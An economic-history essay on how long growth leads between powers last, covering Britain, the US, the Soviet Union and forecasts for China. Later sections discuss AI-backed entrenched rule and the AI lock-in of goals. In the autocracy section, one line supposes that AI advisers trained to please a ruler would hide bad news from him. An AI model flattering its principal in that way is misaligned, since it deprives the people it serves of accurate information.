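Bairoch's figures for industrial output per head suggest that other countries needed more than access to machines. In 1830 Britain's figure was 25 and that of the German lands was 9, a ratio of nearly three to one. By 1860, seventeen years after Britain lifted its ban on exporting machines, the figures were 64 and 15, a ratio of more than four to one. Germany had only just reached the level that Britain had passed by 1800. It later closed much of the gap, and by 1913 it was about where Britain had been in 1880, so its lag had shrunk from sixty years to a little over thirty.

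Countries also needed coal, railways, engineers and firms able to use the machines. Tilly (2010), an essay on European industrialisation, links the spread of industry through north-western Europe to trade and especially to market-friendly reforms, and its slower spread in eastern Europe to the lack of them. The bans may have delayed particular industries, but they can't explain why catching up took so long after they ended.

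### How Britain lost its lead

Britain never had the world's largest economy, according to Maddison's figures, which are adjusted for purchasing power. In 1870 it ranked third, behind China and India and just ahead of the United States. It led in manufacturing and, among the large economies, in income per head. By 1913 the United States, China, Germany and the territory that later became the Soviet Union all had larger economies.

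Britain's economy grew by an average of 1.9 per cent a year from 1870 to 1913, only about 0.2 points below the world average. It fell in the ranking because the United States grew two points a year faster than Britain and Germany 0.9 points faster. Over those 43 years, even Germany's smaller margin raised its economy from 72 per cent of the size of Britain's to 106 per cent. The Anglo-German naval rivalry before 1914 developed as that gap closed.

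German industry had begun catching up well before 1870. In *The Crafts–Harley view of German industrialization*, Pfister (2020) finds rapid catch-up growth in Germany's leading industrial sectors from the 1840s to the 1870s. As in Britain, these sectors were at first too small to make total output accelerate sharply.

Crafts finds that British productivity growth slowed. Output per hour worked grew by 2.06 per cent a year from 1856 to 1873, but by only 1.18 per cent a year from 1873 to 1899. Many historians have focused on a later slowdown, just before the First World War, which looks mild in the newer data. In America, growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more labour and capital do not explain, rose from 0.4 per cent a year between 1855 and 1890 to 1.3 per cent a year between 1890 and 1905. British growth on the same measure was about 0.4 per cent a year from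 1899 to 1913. Historians still disagree about whether Britain's slower growth was a British failure, since America had advantages of size and resources that no British policy could have reproduced.

British investors also financed some of the countries that were overtaking Britain. By 1914 they owned about £4 billion of assets abroad, roughly two-fifths of the world's foreign investment, and about a fifth of that was in the United States. Much of the money went into railways. Critics have argued that British industry needed the capital more, while others reply that foreign investments paid better and that the railways brought Britain cheaper food. The profits went to British owners, but Britain's GDP left them out because it counts only what is produced at home. Britain's 8.2 per cent of world GDP in 1913 therefore understates the income its government could tax or borrow.

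## What did American and Soviet growth do to the balance of power?

The United States grew about two percentage points a year faster than Britain for most of the century before 1914, and by 1945 it was far ahead of every other great power. The Soviet Union grew fast enough after 1928 to become the second superpower, and many Western economists expected it to overtake the United States. But its growth slowed, and by the mid-1970s it had stopped gaining on the United States.

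### How the United States passed Britain

By Maddison's figures, the American economy was 98 per cent the size of Britain's in 1870 and passed it within a couple of years, about a decade before the date Kennedy gives. By 1913 it was 2.3 times as large as Britain's.

An economy's growth rate is roughly its population growth plus its growth in output per head. Between 1820 and 1870, America's population grew about 2 percentage points a year faster than Britain's, while its output per head grew only 0.1 points faster. Almost all of the gap in growth came from immigration, high birth rates and new land. From 1870 to 1913, population added 1.2 points a year to the gap and output per head added 0.8. Americans overtook the British in income per head only around the turn of the century, a generation after their economy had become the larger one.

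The larger economy did not immediately make the United States a military power. By 1890 the country probably had the largest economy in the world, yet it had only about 40,000 soldiers and sailors, while Germany had about half a million. It then built a modern navy and defeated Spain in 1898, and Britain accepted American primacy in the western hemisphere without a fight. In the First World War the United States raised an army of about four million within nineteen months, because it already had the people and the industry.

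### The American peak of 1945

The United States probably did not produce half of the world's GDP in 1945, although people often say it did. It may have produced half of the world's manufactures. On Maddison's figures, America had about a fifth of world output just before the war, and its economy doubled between 1938 and 1945. If output elsewhere had stayed the same, the American share would have risen to a third. It could have reached half only if output elsewhere had halved. Germany and Japan were in ruins, but Latin America, Canada, Australia and much of Africa and Asia had escaped most of the fighting. If output elsewhere fell by a tenth, the American share was about 36 per cent.

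How much of that rise came from destruction abroad depends on what would have happened without the war. If other countries had grown by 2 per cent a year, the doubling of the American economy would still have raised its share of world output to 30 per cent. On these assumptions, the war's damage elsewhere added about 6 points to the American share, and American growth added about 10. But the war also caused much of that growth, as factories left idle by the Depression hired unemployed workers to build weapons. When the arms orders stopped, American output fell by about a fifth in 1946, according to Maddison's figures.

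The American share of world output fell from 27 per cent in 1950 to 22 per cent in 1973. Over those years, Western Europe's output per head rose from about 48 to 68 per cent of the American level, but its share of world output stayed at about 26 per cent because the world economy grew as fast as Western Europe's. Japan's share rose from 3 to 8 per cent, nearly as many points as the United States lost.

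The United States helped these countries catch up. It gave Western Europe about $13 billion under the Marshall Plan, opened its own market to European and Japanese goods, and paid for much of its allies' defence. It did so largely to contain the Soviet Union, and its allies' output added to the American side's strength in that contest. In 1960 the United States and its allies produced three times as much as the Soviet Union and its Warsaw Pact allies. *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance During the Cold War* (Trachtenberg, 2018) reports that the CIA calculated much the same ratio for 1970 and 1980. Although America's share of world output had fallen, its alliance was no weaker against the Soviet Union.

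### How large did the Soviet economy become?

The table shows Soviet growth from 1928, when Stalin's first Five-Year Plan began, to 1985, leaving out the 1940s. *The rise and decline of the Soviet economy* (Allen 2001) uses these estimates, which come from the economist Gur Ofer. Gross national product (GNP) is GDP plus net income from abroad, and for the Soviet Union the two were almost equal. Productivity in the table means total factor productivity.

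| Growth, % a year | 1928–40 | 1950–60 | 1960–70 | 1970–75 | 1975–80 | 1980–85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output (GNP) | 5.8 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 3.7 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Capital | 9.0 | 9.5 | 8.0 | 7.9 | 6.8 | 6.3 |
| Labour | 3.3 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Productivity | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.0 | −0.4 | −0.5 |

Allen argues that between 1928 and 1970 only Japan clearly outgrew the Soviet Union in output per head. The economists interviewed in Broadstreet's *What Did Stalinist Industrialization Accomplish?* are less impressed. In their model, Stalin's economy did only slightly better up to 1940 than Russia would have done if its growth trend under the tsars had continued.

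Soviet official statistics showed much faster growth than Western estimates. Harrison (2002), in *Economic Growth and Slowdown*, puts average growth from 1950 to 1987 at 5.2 per cent a year in the official figures and 3.8 per cent in the CIA's. The 5.2 per cent is probably a slip, because he also says that official output rose 10.8-fold, which requires growth of 6.6 per cent a year. Grigorii Khanin, a Soviet economist who attacked the official numbers, also arrived at 3.8 per cent. Growth slows sharply in all three series.

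Estimates of the Soviet economy's size differed much more. CIA analysts valued each country's output in both dollars and rubles, as the agency's *Rubles Versus Dollars* explains, because an economy tends to look larger at the other country's prices. They usually published the geometric mean of the two ratios of Soviet to American output. In the CIA's 1984 estimates, Soviet GNP peaked at 58 per cent of America's in 1975, then slipped to 55 per cent. On Maddison's figures the peak was about 44 per cent, also in the mid-1970s. Allen uses Maddison's data but thinks the United States is the wrong comparison for a country that was so poor in 1928.

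Soviet output per head was lower still. Harrison, also using Maddison's data, puts it at a little over a third of the American level in both 1964 and 1973. He lists other economists' estimates for the late 1980s, which range from 12 to 57 per cent. The Soviet population was about a sixth larger than the American, so these estimates imply a total economy between 14 and 66 per cent of the size of America's.

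Beckley uses GDP times GDP per head as a proxy for a country's net resources. By this measure, the Soviet Union in 1973 had only about 15 per cent of the net resources of the United States. It remained a military equal by spending an unusually large share of its output on the armed forces. The CIA eventually concluded that defence took 12 per cent of Soviet GDP in the late 1960s and 16 per cent in the early 1980s. If the Soviet economy was 55 per cent the size of America's, that 16 per cent equalled about 9 per cent of American GDP, while the United States was spending about 6 per cent of its GDP on defence. Soviet growth therefore produced a bipolar world even though the Soviet economy did not catch up with America's.

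### The forecasts that the Soviet Union would overtake

In the late 1950s, it seemed plausible that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one. The economist Calvin Hoover wrote in 1957 that this might happen by the early 1970s (Krugman 1994, *The Myth of Asia's Miracle*). Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, told Congress in 1959 that Soviet industry might keep growing at 8 or 9 per cent a year and narrow the gap dangerously by 1970. John F. Kennedy raised the same fear in the 1960 presidential campaign.

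The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev set a goal that was out of reach on these trends. He predicted that Soviet production per head would pass America's by about 1970, and in 1961 the Communist Party wrote the goal into its programme. The CIA later put Soviet GNP in 1961 at 48 per cent of America's, and GNP per head at about 40 per cent. To close that gap in nine years, Soviet output per head would have had to grow about ten percentage points a year faster than America's.

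Paul Samuelson, whose *Economics* was the best-known textbook in the field, made a more careful forecast that lasted much longer. In the 1961 edition, he estimated that Soviet GNP was about half of America's and might overtake it as early as 1984 or as late as 1997, according to Marginal Revolution's *Soviet Growth & American Textbooks* (2010). Later editions kept the analysis but had moved the dates to 2002 and 2012 by 1980. Levy and Peart (2011), in *Soviet growth and American textbooks*, found the contradiction behind these revisions: for two decades, American textbooks said the Soviet economy was growing faster, yet kept the ratio of Soviet to American output the same.

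By the compounding formula, Samuelson was assuming that Soviet growth would exceed American growth by about 1.9 to 2.9 percentage points a year. An economy half the size of its rival needs the larger differential to draw level in 24 years and the smaller one to do so in 37. The differential was about that large in the 1950s. CIA's *A Comparison of the US and Soviet Economies* (1973) gives Soviet growth of 6.3 per cent a year from 1951 to 1960 and American growth of 3.2 per cent. But for 1961 to 1965 it gives 5.0 and 4.3 per cent, and at that pace the Soviet Union would have needed about a century to catch up. If Samuelson still put the ratio at half in 1980, his new dates implied a differential of between 2.2 and 3.2 points, no lower than before, although the Soviet Union had barely gained on the United States in the previous twenty years.

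Brad DeLong has defended these forecasts as a reasonable use of the standard growth model, in which a country that invests more of its income becomes richer. Bet On It's *The Solow Model and Soviet Growth Optimism* describes and disputes his argument. In that model, under the usual assumption that capital earns a third of income, a country that doubles its investment share ends up with only about 40 per cent more output per worker. It grows faster until it reaches that level, then returns to its previous growth rate. As late as 1989, Samuelson's textbook said that a socialist command economy could "function and even thrive", according to Bet On It's *Why Were American Econ Textbooks So Pro-Soviet?*.

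### Did the CIA get it wrong?

After the Cold War, the CIA took much of the blame for misjudging the Soviet economy. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan said the agency had put the economy at three times its true size and missed its slowdown.

The charge about the slowdown is wrong. A 1954 CIA paper projected that the Soviet economy would grow by 4.2 or 5.2 per cent a year up to 1975, depending on how much the country invested. In 1982 the agency estimated that actual growth over the period had been 5.1 per cent a year, according to Noren in *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy*. A 1960 forecast of 80 per cent growth over the next decade was too high, since the rate in Allen's table comes to 66 per cent over ten years. But in January 1964 the CIA announced that growth had fallen below 2.5 per cent in the two previous years, and President Johnson sent a delegation to brief America's allies. Bad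 harvests explained much of that drop, and growth partly recovered. After 1970 the CIA reported lower growth in each successive period.

The CIA's estimates of the size of the Soviet economy are harder to defend. Trachtenberg concedes that they were probably too high, but he thinks the evidence for a threefold error is weak, because an economy that small could not have supported the Soviet armed forces. Maddison (1998), in *Measuring the Performance of a Communist Command Economy*, also thought the criticism too harsh and especially praised the CIA's work on growth rates. His own ratio of Soviet to American output was still well below the agency's. If the true ratio was 44 per cent, an estimate of 58 per cent would be a serious error, but far smaller than the one Moynihan alleged.

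### Why piling up capital stopped working

Economists often describe an economy's output, Y, with a simple production function:

Y = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

K is capital, such as machines, buildings and roads. L is labour, and A is technique, meaning how much the economy gets from a given amount of both. The exponents mean that 3 per cent more capital raises output by about 1 per cent if nothing else changes. For growth rates the formula becomes:

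growth of Y = growth of A + 1/3 × growth of K + 2/3 × growth of L

For the Soviet Union in the 1950s, this gives 1.6 percentage points of growth from technique, 3.2 from capital and 0.8 from labour, a total of 5.6 per cent, close to the 5.7 in the table. For 1980 to 1985, it gives −0.5 from technique, 2.1 from capital and 0.5 from labour, or about 2 per cent in total.

Soviet capital was growing much faster than output, which could not continue. In the 1950s, capital per ruble of output was rising fast enough to double in about twenty years. After that doubling, the country would need to invest twice as large a share of its output just to keep capital growing at the same rate. It raised that share from about 23 per cent in the late 1950s to 27 per cent in 1969, but capital growth still slowed. Abram Bergson, a Harvard economist who had been cautiously optimistic about Soviet growth in 1961,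 recognised this problem within a few years. Krugman argues more generally that growth from adding inputs must meet diminishing returns, and that only rising output per unit of input can keep income per head growing.

He goes too far in saying that nothing was left to explain once economists had counted the inputs. On Ofer's figures, productivity grew by about 1.5 per cent a year until 1970 and accounted for more than a quarter of Soviet growth. The end of that productivity growth accounts for more than half of the slowdown.

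Martin Weitzman offered a different explanation in 1970. How quickly returns diminish depends on how easily machines can replace workers, which economists measure by the *elasticity of substitution*. It is zero if every machine needs its own operator, because a machine without one adds nothing. It is 1 in the production function above, and Weitzman estimated it at 0.4 for the Soviet Union. The table compares these two values for an economy that starts with output per worker at 100 and capital earning a third of income, then adds capital without improving its technique.

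| Capital per worker | Output per worker, elasticity 1 | Output per worker, elasticity 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubled | 126 | 118 |
| Four times | 159 | 126 |
| Eight times | 200 | 129 |
| Without limit | No ceiling | 131 |

If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 1, each doubling of capital per worker raises output by 26 per cent, but if it is 0.4, the third doubling adds less than 3 per cent.

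Easterly and Fischer's *The Soviet Economic Decline* (1995) supported Weitzman. They found that Soviet growth from 1960 to 1989 was the worst in the world after accounting for investment and education. Japan and South Korea had also relied heavily on capital, so Easterly and Fischer attributed the Soviet slowdown to the low elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, which could explain all of it even if productivity grew steadily.

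Beare (2008), in *The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited*, then found an error in their statistics. Correcting it raised the estimated elasticity from 0.37 to 0.75 and showed productivity growth falling from decade to decade, according to Saul (2017), in *Low elasticity of substitution or extensive growth?*. At 0.75, the ceiling in the table would be about 338 instead of 131, too high to stop growth by itself. Easterly and Fischer (2008), in *Reply to Brendan Beare*, accepted the correction but said that a modified model still gave a low elasticity.

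Allen thinks the low elasticity is an illusion created by wasted investment. In 1950 Japan had less output per head than the Soviet Union. Both countries raised investment to more than a third of output by 1989, and by then Japan's output per head was two and a half times the Soviet Union's. In the Soviet iron and steel industry, capital rose by 55 per cent between 1975 and 1985, while output rose by 10 per cent and employment by 9 per cent. Managers had put most of the money into rebuilding old plants, while Japan had built large new mills on the coast. A statistician looking only at the totals would conclude that capital could not replace labour, when the planners had invested it badly. Allen also blames the arms race for taking scientists and engineers away from civilian industry.

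The labour shortage was real, though. The share of first-shift jobs left unfilled rose from 1 per cent in 1960 to 12 per cent in 1985, so some new machines had nobody to run them. Allen accepts that the end of surplus labour changed the problem, and he criticises Soviet leaders for responding badly. It is unclear from the evidence how much of the slowdown came from diminishing returns and how much from poor investment and weak innovation.

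### What observers could have known

Some of the reasons for the slowdown were visible while the Soviet economy was still growing at about 5 per cent a year. In 1962 the Berkeley economist Gregory Grossman argued that central commands could not run an increasingly complex economy. By the late 1960s, many Western specialists thought the Soviet Union had used up its easy gains from moving people into industry and copying simple foreign machines.

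But they disagreed about the cause of the slowdown. The CIA at first blamed higher military spending. A 1970 CIA paper found that returns to new investment were "strongly diminishing", but the dispute over which production function to use continued, and the agency kept using the simpler one. None of this analysis showed that the Soviet state would dissolve in 1991.

Japan's growth slowed too, although its productivity had risen quickly. In 1973 its GDP was 27 per cent of America's by Krugman's figures, or about 35 per cent by Maddison's. Krugman calculates that Japan's GDP would have passed America's by 1998 if both countries had kept growing at the previous decade's rates. But Japan had grown partly by adopting techniques that richer countries already used, and that source of growth shrank as it caught up.

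A lead in growth rates can therefore disappear without a war, a revolution or any action by rivals. How long it is likely to last depends on what produces it. The Soviet lead came mainly from adding capital faster than workers, which can sustain fast growth for only so long. That limit would loosen if AI could do the workers' jobs. The American lead over Britain lasted much longer, and for most of that time it came from faster population growth.

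## How long do growth differences last, and would entrenched rule prolong them?

If one economy grows three percentage points a year faster than another for 50 years, the ratio of their sizes increases by a factor of about 4.5. If the growth gap starts at three points but halves every ten years, the ratio increases by a factor of only about 1.5. Another century would add almost nothing, because the growth gap is down to a tenth of a point by year 50. A state that steadily outgrew the rest of the world by three points a year would go from a quarter of world output to half in 37 years. If its growth advantage halved every decade, that advantage would have to start at nearly eight points for the state ever to reach half.

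### How quickly leads have faded

A country's growth in one decade has done little to predict its growth in the next. Easterly, Kremer and colleagues (1993), in *Good Policy or Good Luck?*, compared growth in output per worker across decades and found correlations of only about 0.1 to 0.3. A correlation of 1 would mean that countries kept their leads and lags in full proportion, and 0 would mean that past growth didn't help predict future growth. In their sample of 115 countries, many that beat the average between 1960 and 1973 fell below it between 1974 and 1988. Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and Botswana did well in both periods, and the correlation halves without them. Growth was no more persistent over longer periods. For 23 OECD and Latin American countries since 1870, the correlation between one 30-year period and the next was 0.12.

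Pritchett and Summers (2014), in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, repeated the exercise for income per head with data up to 2010.

| Decades compared | Correlation of growth rates | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| 1950s and 1960s | 0.36 | 66 |
| 1960s and 1970s | 0.34 | 108 |
| 1970s and 1980s | 0.34 | 142 |
| 1980s and 1990s | 0.36 | 142 |
| 1990s and 2000s | 0.24 | 142 |
| 1970s and 2000s | −0.02 | 142 |

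Even at the highest of these correlations, growth in one decade accounts for only about 13 per cent of the variation in growth in the next.

They also list 28 episodes in which income per head grew by more than 6 per cent a year. The median episode lasted nine years, though their method leaves out any shorter than eight. By 2010, 21 of the episodes had ended, and growth slowed after 19 of them. The median growth rate afterwards was 2.1 per cent, about the world average. China's boom began in 1977 and was still going when the data end, though its growth has slowed since. Only the booms in Taiwan, at 32 years, and South Korea, at 29, came close to lasting as long. Brazil's income per head grew by 5.2 per cent a year from 1967 to 1980 and then hardly at all for 22 years.

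The fastest-growing countries have mostly had good luck as well as good policies, and the luck is unlikely to repeat. This is *regression to the mean*, and it applies equally when someone searches recent growth rates for a state that might outgrow the world.

Small leads have sometimes lasted much longer. In a separate paper, Pritchett gives annual growth from 1870 to 1980 as 1.84 per cent in the United States and 1.24 per cent in Britain. That gap of 0.6 points nearly doubled American income per head relative to British. Pritchett and Summers estimate that countries growing faster than average kept about 44 per cent of their lead into the next decade, while slower ones kept only 7 per cent of their shortfall. But if a three-point lead shrank to 44 per cent of its size each decade, it would eventually multiply relative income per head only about 1.7 times. Size does not seem to help either,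 since growth persisted less in large countries than in small ones.

All these figures are for output per worker or per head. Leads in total output may last somewhat longer, because Easterly and colleagues found that labour-force growth was much more persistent than output growth. America's long lead over Britain, which came mostly from population, fits that pattern.

### Stable countries, unstable growth

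Easterly and colleagues found that countries mostly keep the same policies, so policy changes seem unlikely to explain why their growth rates change. Most of the traits that economists use to explain growth, such as school enrolment, had correlations of 0.6 to 0.9 from one decade to the next. External shocks changed much more. When a country's export prices rose relative to its import prices by enough to add 1 per cent of GDP a year, its growth rose by about 0.85 percentage points. Policies explained more of the variation in growth than shocks did in the 1970s, but less in the 1980s.

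Easterly and colleagues consider two ways to make sense of this. In one, each country has its own underlying growth rate, which its policies determine, and luck pushes actual growth above or below it. Then:

persistence = C / (C + L)

C is the variance (the squared spread) of underlying growth rates across countries, and L is the variance that luck adds in each period. Persistence is C/(C + L), so an estimate of about a third makes L twice as large as C. A state whose annual growth led a rival's by three percentage points in one decade would then be expected to lead by one point in each later decade. That smaller lead would compound slowly, and over 50 years, including the first decade, the state's economy would double relative to its rival's.

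In the other model, worldwide technical progress sets every country's long-run growth rate, and a country's policies determine only how rich it is compared with the leaders. A reform brings fast growth until the country reaches its new relative level. Countries large and advanced enough to produce much of the world's new technology are an exception, but others eventually share the growth from their discoveries. Pritchett and Summers favour something like this model because growth rates change constantly, and traits that hardly change are unlikely to explain this.

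### Would an entrenched power grow more slowly?

The economist Mancur Olson's *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982) gives a reason to expect stagnation in an entrenched power, where AI keeps the rulers in office. Olson argued that stable societies accumulate lobbies and cartels, which protect their members' incomes and resist new methods. In his account, Germany and Japan outgrew Britain after 1945 partly because defeat had broken up many of these groups. An entrenched power might never go through such a disruption. But these groups are strong partly because governments need votes and labour, so rulers who relied on machines could ignore many of them.

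Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2006) that rulers sometimes block new technology because economic change could strengthen their opponents. Tsarist Russia was slow to build railways partly for this reason. They argue that rulers do this only when they have some security and could still lose it. Rulers who face strong competition risk losing power if they fall behind, and fully secure rulers have nothing to fear from growth. By that reasoning, a regime might hold back AI while it was becoming entrenched and welcome it once it was secure.

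Secure rule might even help growth. *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) takes from Olson's later work the argument that a dictator who expects to fall soon has reason to seize what he can. One who expects to rule for decades gains more from letting the economy grow.

An entrenched power would also avoid the slowdowns that often follow regime change. Pritchett and Summers list 22 large moves towards democracy that began after a decade of above-average growth. Growth then fell in every case except South Korea's in 1987, by 3.5 percentage points on average. That overstates the effect of the transitions, because these countries had been growing at 4.8 per cent and would probably have slowed anyway. If they had kept a third of their lead over a world average of 2 per cent, as countries typically did, growth would have fallen by about 1.9 points. Regression to the mean could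 explain roughly half of the drop.

### What the record of autocracies shows

Autocracies differ widely in how fast they grow. Blattman and colleagues separate *personalist* autocracies, where one person or a small elite holds power, from those in which a party or other institution limits the ruler. Across 176 countries from 1961 to 2010, annual growth averaged 2.4 per cent in democracies, 2.31 per cent in institutionalised autocracies and 1.37 per cent in personalist ones. The result depends on the measure of personal rule. In their main test, Blattman and colleagues tried seven pairings of measures and found a clear penalty in three, with income about 1 per cent lower in the first year after a country moved from institutionalised to personalist rule. They link the penalty to some combination of low private investment, poor public services and conflict.

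It isn't clear which kind of autocracy an entrenched power would resemble. The Chinese Communist Party and Mexico's former ruling party could restrain a leader because he needed their members to govern. If AI did the governing, a leader could do without them, so personalist rule may be the closer comparison. Blattman and colleagues also mention that personalist rulers hear little bad news because subordinates are afraid to deliver it. AI advisers might report it, unless the ruler had trained them to please him.

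Hereditary monarchy offers a partial test of whether secure tenure and orderly succession help growth. Knutsen (2018, *Autocracy and Variation in Economic Development Outcomes*) uses data from 1789 onward and finds that single-party autocracies grew about 1.2 percentage points a year faster than monarchies. He contrasts this with earlier studies of recent decades, which found that monarchies protect property better than other autocracies and have fewer currency crises. The test is only partial because kings faced coups and revolutions, but expecting to rule for a long time clearly did not guarantee growth.

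Knutsen also finds that countries' average growth over a decade varies more among autocracies, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the mean) of 3.2 percentage points, compared with 2.1 among democracies. In the worst 5 per cent of decades under autocracy, income per head shrank by about a quarter or more. Some of the difference may come from the period covered, because the early decades include few democracies. He still finds growth more volatile under autocracy when he compares regimes in the same year, but the result weakens once he allows for lasting differences between countries.

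This spread might produce lasting growth differences if autocracies with good rulers keep them, but the evidence on how much rulers affect growth is mixed. Knutsen cites Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, who found that growth tended to change when an autocrat died in office but not when a democratic leader did. Easterly and Pennings, however, find that average growth during a leader's time in office reveals very little about the leader's contribution, and that some celebrated "benevolent autocrats" rank below leaders few people praise. Much of the variation also occurs within a single regime, as in China, where the Communist Party ruled through both the famine of the Great Leap Forward and the later boom.

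Official figures also exaggerate autocratic growth. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared reported GDP in 184 countries from 1992 to 2013 with night-time light seen from satellites, which governments can't easily fake. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported more growth than democracies. He estimates that autocracies overstate their growth by about 35 per cent, so a true rate of 2 per cent would be reported as 2.7 per cent. Martinez told the Harris School of Public Policy that the inflated numbers are mostly for public investment and government consumption, which, unlike trade, outsiders can't check.

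Suppose an autocracy reports growth of 6 per cent and a democracy 3 per cent. If the autocracy exaggerates by 35 per cent and the democracy reports honestly, the true rates are about 4.4 and 3 per cent. Over 50 years, the ratio of the autocracy's output to the democracy's would then double, rather than grow 4.5 times as the reported rates imply. The 35 per cent is an average, so it can't be used to correct any single country's figures, and democracies sometimes overstate growth too. Chan and colleagues, using the same kind of satellite data, found that governments in democracies gained support after doing so.

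### Could AI freeze policy in place?

In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI could allow an institution to pursue the same goals for millions of years. The institution could store an exact digital record of its goals, keep many copies, and use AI systems to detect any drift from them. A ruler's death has often led to a change of policy, but it might not under such a system. No government has done this, so its effect on growth can only be inferred from regimes that lacked the technology.

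Freezing policy would not by itself make growth differences last. In the first of Easterly and colleagues' two models, each country's policies are already fixed, and persistence is still only about a third because luck matters so much. An entrenched government would still face wars and swings in the price of its imports. Persistence would rise if AI made luck matter less or made countries' underlying growth rates more different. Doubling the spread of underlying rates, with luck unchanged, would raise persistence from one-third to two-thirds. So AI might make growth differences last longer if some states used it far better than others, even without entrenched rule.

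Bad policy is probably easier to preserve than good policy, because growth-friendly policies have to change as an economy develops, while bad ones can hold back growth without changing. Pritchett and Summers infer that even the most favourable conditions add less and less to growth unless a country keeps improving them, and the Soviet investment drive stopped working under the same party that had launched it. A ruler could lock in the goal of fast growth and let AI choose the means, but he would then have to accept means he disliked. In the past, slumps ended sooner than booms, and one likely reason is that failing governments fell or changed course, as China did after Mao died in 1976. AI-backed rule could keep both a failing government and its policies in place.

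A leader might then pull ahead for a long time because its rivals were stuck with bad policy. To outgrow the world this way, it would need every large rival to be stuck, since even one that kept pace would hold down the leader's share. If a leader had five large rivals, and each had an independent 50% chance of locking in bad policy, the chance that all five would do so is 1 in 32, and the leader could also lock in bad policy itself.

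## When was China's economy expected to overtake America's, and why did the dates move?

Around 2020, several forecasters expected China to have the world's largest economy at market exchange rates by about 2030. Most of the latest forecasts put the date in the 2040s, and some economists doubt that China will ever overtake the United States. Yet since 2021 China's economy has grown faster than America's by nearly as much as forecasters expected. Most of the delay so far comes from American inflation, falling Chinese prices and a weaker yuan, though forecasters have also lowered their forecasts for Chinese growth.

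China's economy is already larger than America's at purchasing power parity (PPP). StatisticsTimes (2025) dates the change to 2014, but the World Bank's price survey for 2017 found the two economies almost equal, so the data can only place it in the mid-2010s. The continuing argument is about the comparison at market exchange rates.

### Two decades of forecasts

Goldman Sachs made the best-known early forecast in 2003, in a report on Brazil, Russia, India and China, which it called the BRICs. As China's economy grew by more than 10 per cent a year, the bank brought its date forward by about fifteen years. In 2008 Albert Keidel, an economist at a Washington think tank, thought high single-digit growth could continue well into the century because domestic demand, rather than exports, drove it. He expected China's economy to overtake America's by 2035 and to be twice its size by 2050, according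 to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *China Will Surpass U.S. Economically by 2035, Double by Midcentury* (2008). That announcement doesn't specify an exchange rate, so his date may not be fully comparable with the others.

Ji reports in *China GDP to surpass US around 2035, years later than previously expected* that between 2011 and 2022 Goldman Sachs added ten years to its forecast of when China's economy would overtake America's. The American bank Wells Fargo has delayed its date twice. FXStreet's *China's rise to the world's largest economy is delayed* gives the bank's reasons for the first delay, and Action Forex's *China's Ascension to Top Economy Delayed… Again* (2026) gives its reasons for the second.

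The London-based Centre for Economics and Business Research (Cebr) pushed its forecast back, then brought it forward. EurAsian Times (2026) quotes its early dates of 2028 and 2030. Its previous date was 2057, according to УНІАН's *Росія вилетить з десятки*, a Ukrainian news report. The latest edition of Cebr's *World Economic League Table* gives 2045; a year earlier, Cebr had ruled out any overtaking within 15 years. Cebr brought the date forward mainly because it had become more pessimistic about the United States.

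Improve the News' *Will China's GDP Overtake the US, And If So When?* quotes two of the most sceptical forecasts, from the Japan Center for Economic Research and the consultancy Capital Economics.

| Forecast made | Forecaster | When China overtakes |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Goldman Sachs | about 2040 |
| 2007 | Goldman Sachs | 2027 |
| 2008 | Carnegie Endowment | by 2035 |
| 2011 | Goldman Sachs | about 2025 |
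| 2020 | Cebr | 2028 |
| 2021 | Cebr | 2030 |
| Early 2022 | Wells Fargo | 2032 |
| 2022 | Lowy Institute | about 2030 |
| 2022 | Goldman Sachs | about 2035 |
| December 2022 | Japan Center for Economic Research | not in the next few decades |
| January 2024 | Wells Fargo | 2042 |
| December 2024 | Capital Economics | probably never on a sustained basis |
| December 2024 | Cebr | not within 15 years |
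| December 2025 | Cebr | by 2045 |
| Early 2026 | Wells Fargo | 2049 |

Even if China's economy overtook America's, China would still be far from outgrowing the world. Cebr forecasts that in 2040 America's economy will be $52.9 trillion and China's $47.9 trillion, in a world economy of $227 trillion. Each would produce between a fifth and a quarter of world output.

### Growth, prices and the exchange rate

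The ratio of Chinese to American GDP at market rates can change for three reasons:

annual change in the ratio ≈ (gC − gU) + (pC − pU) + a

Here gC and gU are the real growth rates of China and the United States, pC and pU are their inflation rates, and a is the yuan's rise against the dollar, all in per cent a year.

The IMF expects China's economy to grow by 4.5 per cent in 2026 and America's by 2.3 per cent, according to SteelOrbis' *IMF forecasts global economic growth to slow to 3.1 percent in 2026* (2026). It also expects consumer prices to rise by 1 per cent in China and 3.6 per cent in the United States. Because China's inflation is 2.6 points lower and its growth only 2.2 points higher, its economy would shrink slightly relative to America's in dollars unless the yuan rises against the dollar.

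China's economy grew from 12 per cent of the size of America's in 2000 to about three-quarters in 2021. Between a quarter and a third of that gain came from higher Chinese inflation and a rising yuan. Anyone who extended the trend was assuming that both would continue.

Over the next three years they reversed. The table below uses official growth and price statistics for 2021 to 2024, when the average exchange rate went from about 6.45 to about 7.2 yuan per dollar. Its last column shows how much longer China would need to reach parity if it otherwise gained 2.1 percentage points a year on the United States. That was the gap in growth rates in Goldman Sachs's 2022 forecast, which projected that China would grow by about 4 per cent a year from 2024 to 2029 and the United States by 1.9 per cent.

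| Cause | Effect on China-to-US ratio, 2021–24 | Delay to parity |
|---|---|---|
| Real growth | +5% | 1 year |
| Relative inflation | −11% | 6 years |
| Yuan against the dollar | −10% | 5 years |
| All three | −16% | 12 years |

Real growth still accounts for part of the delay because China's real GDP rose by 5 per cent relative to America's in three years, while a lead of 2.1 points a year would have raised it by about 6.5 per cent. The total delay of 12 years is close to the ten years that Wells Fargo added in January 2024, which it blamed on deflation in China, a weaker yuan than it had forecast and a stronger American economy than expected.

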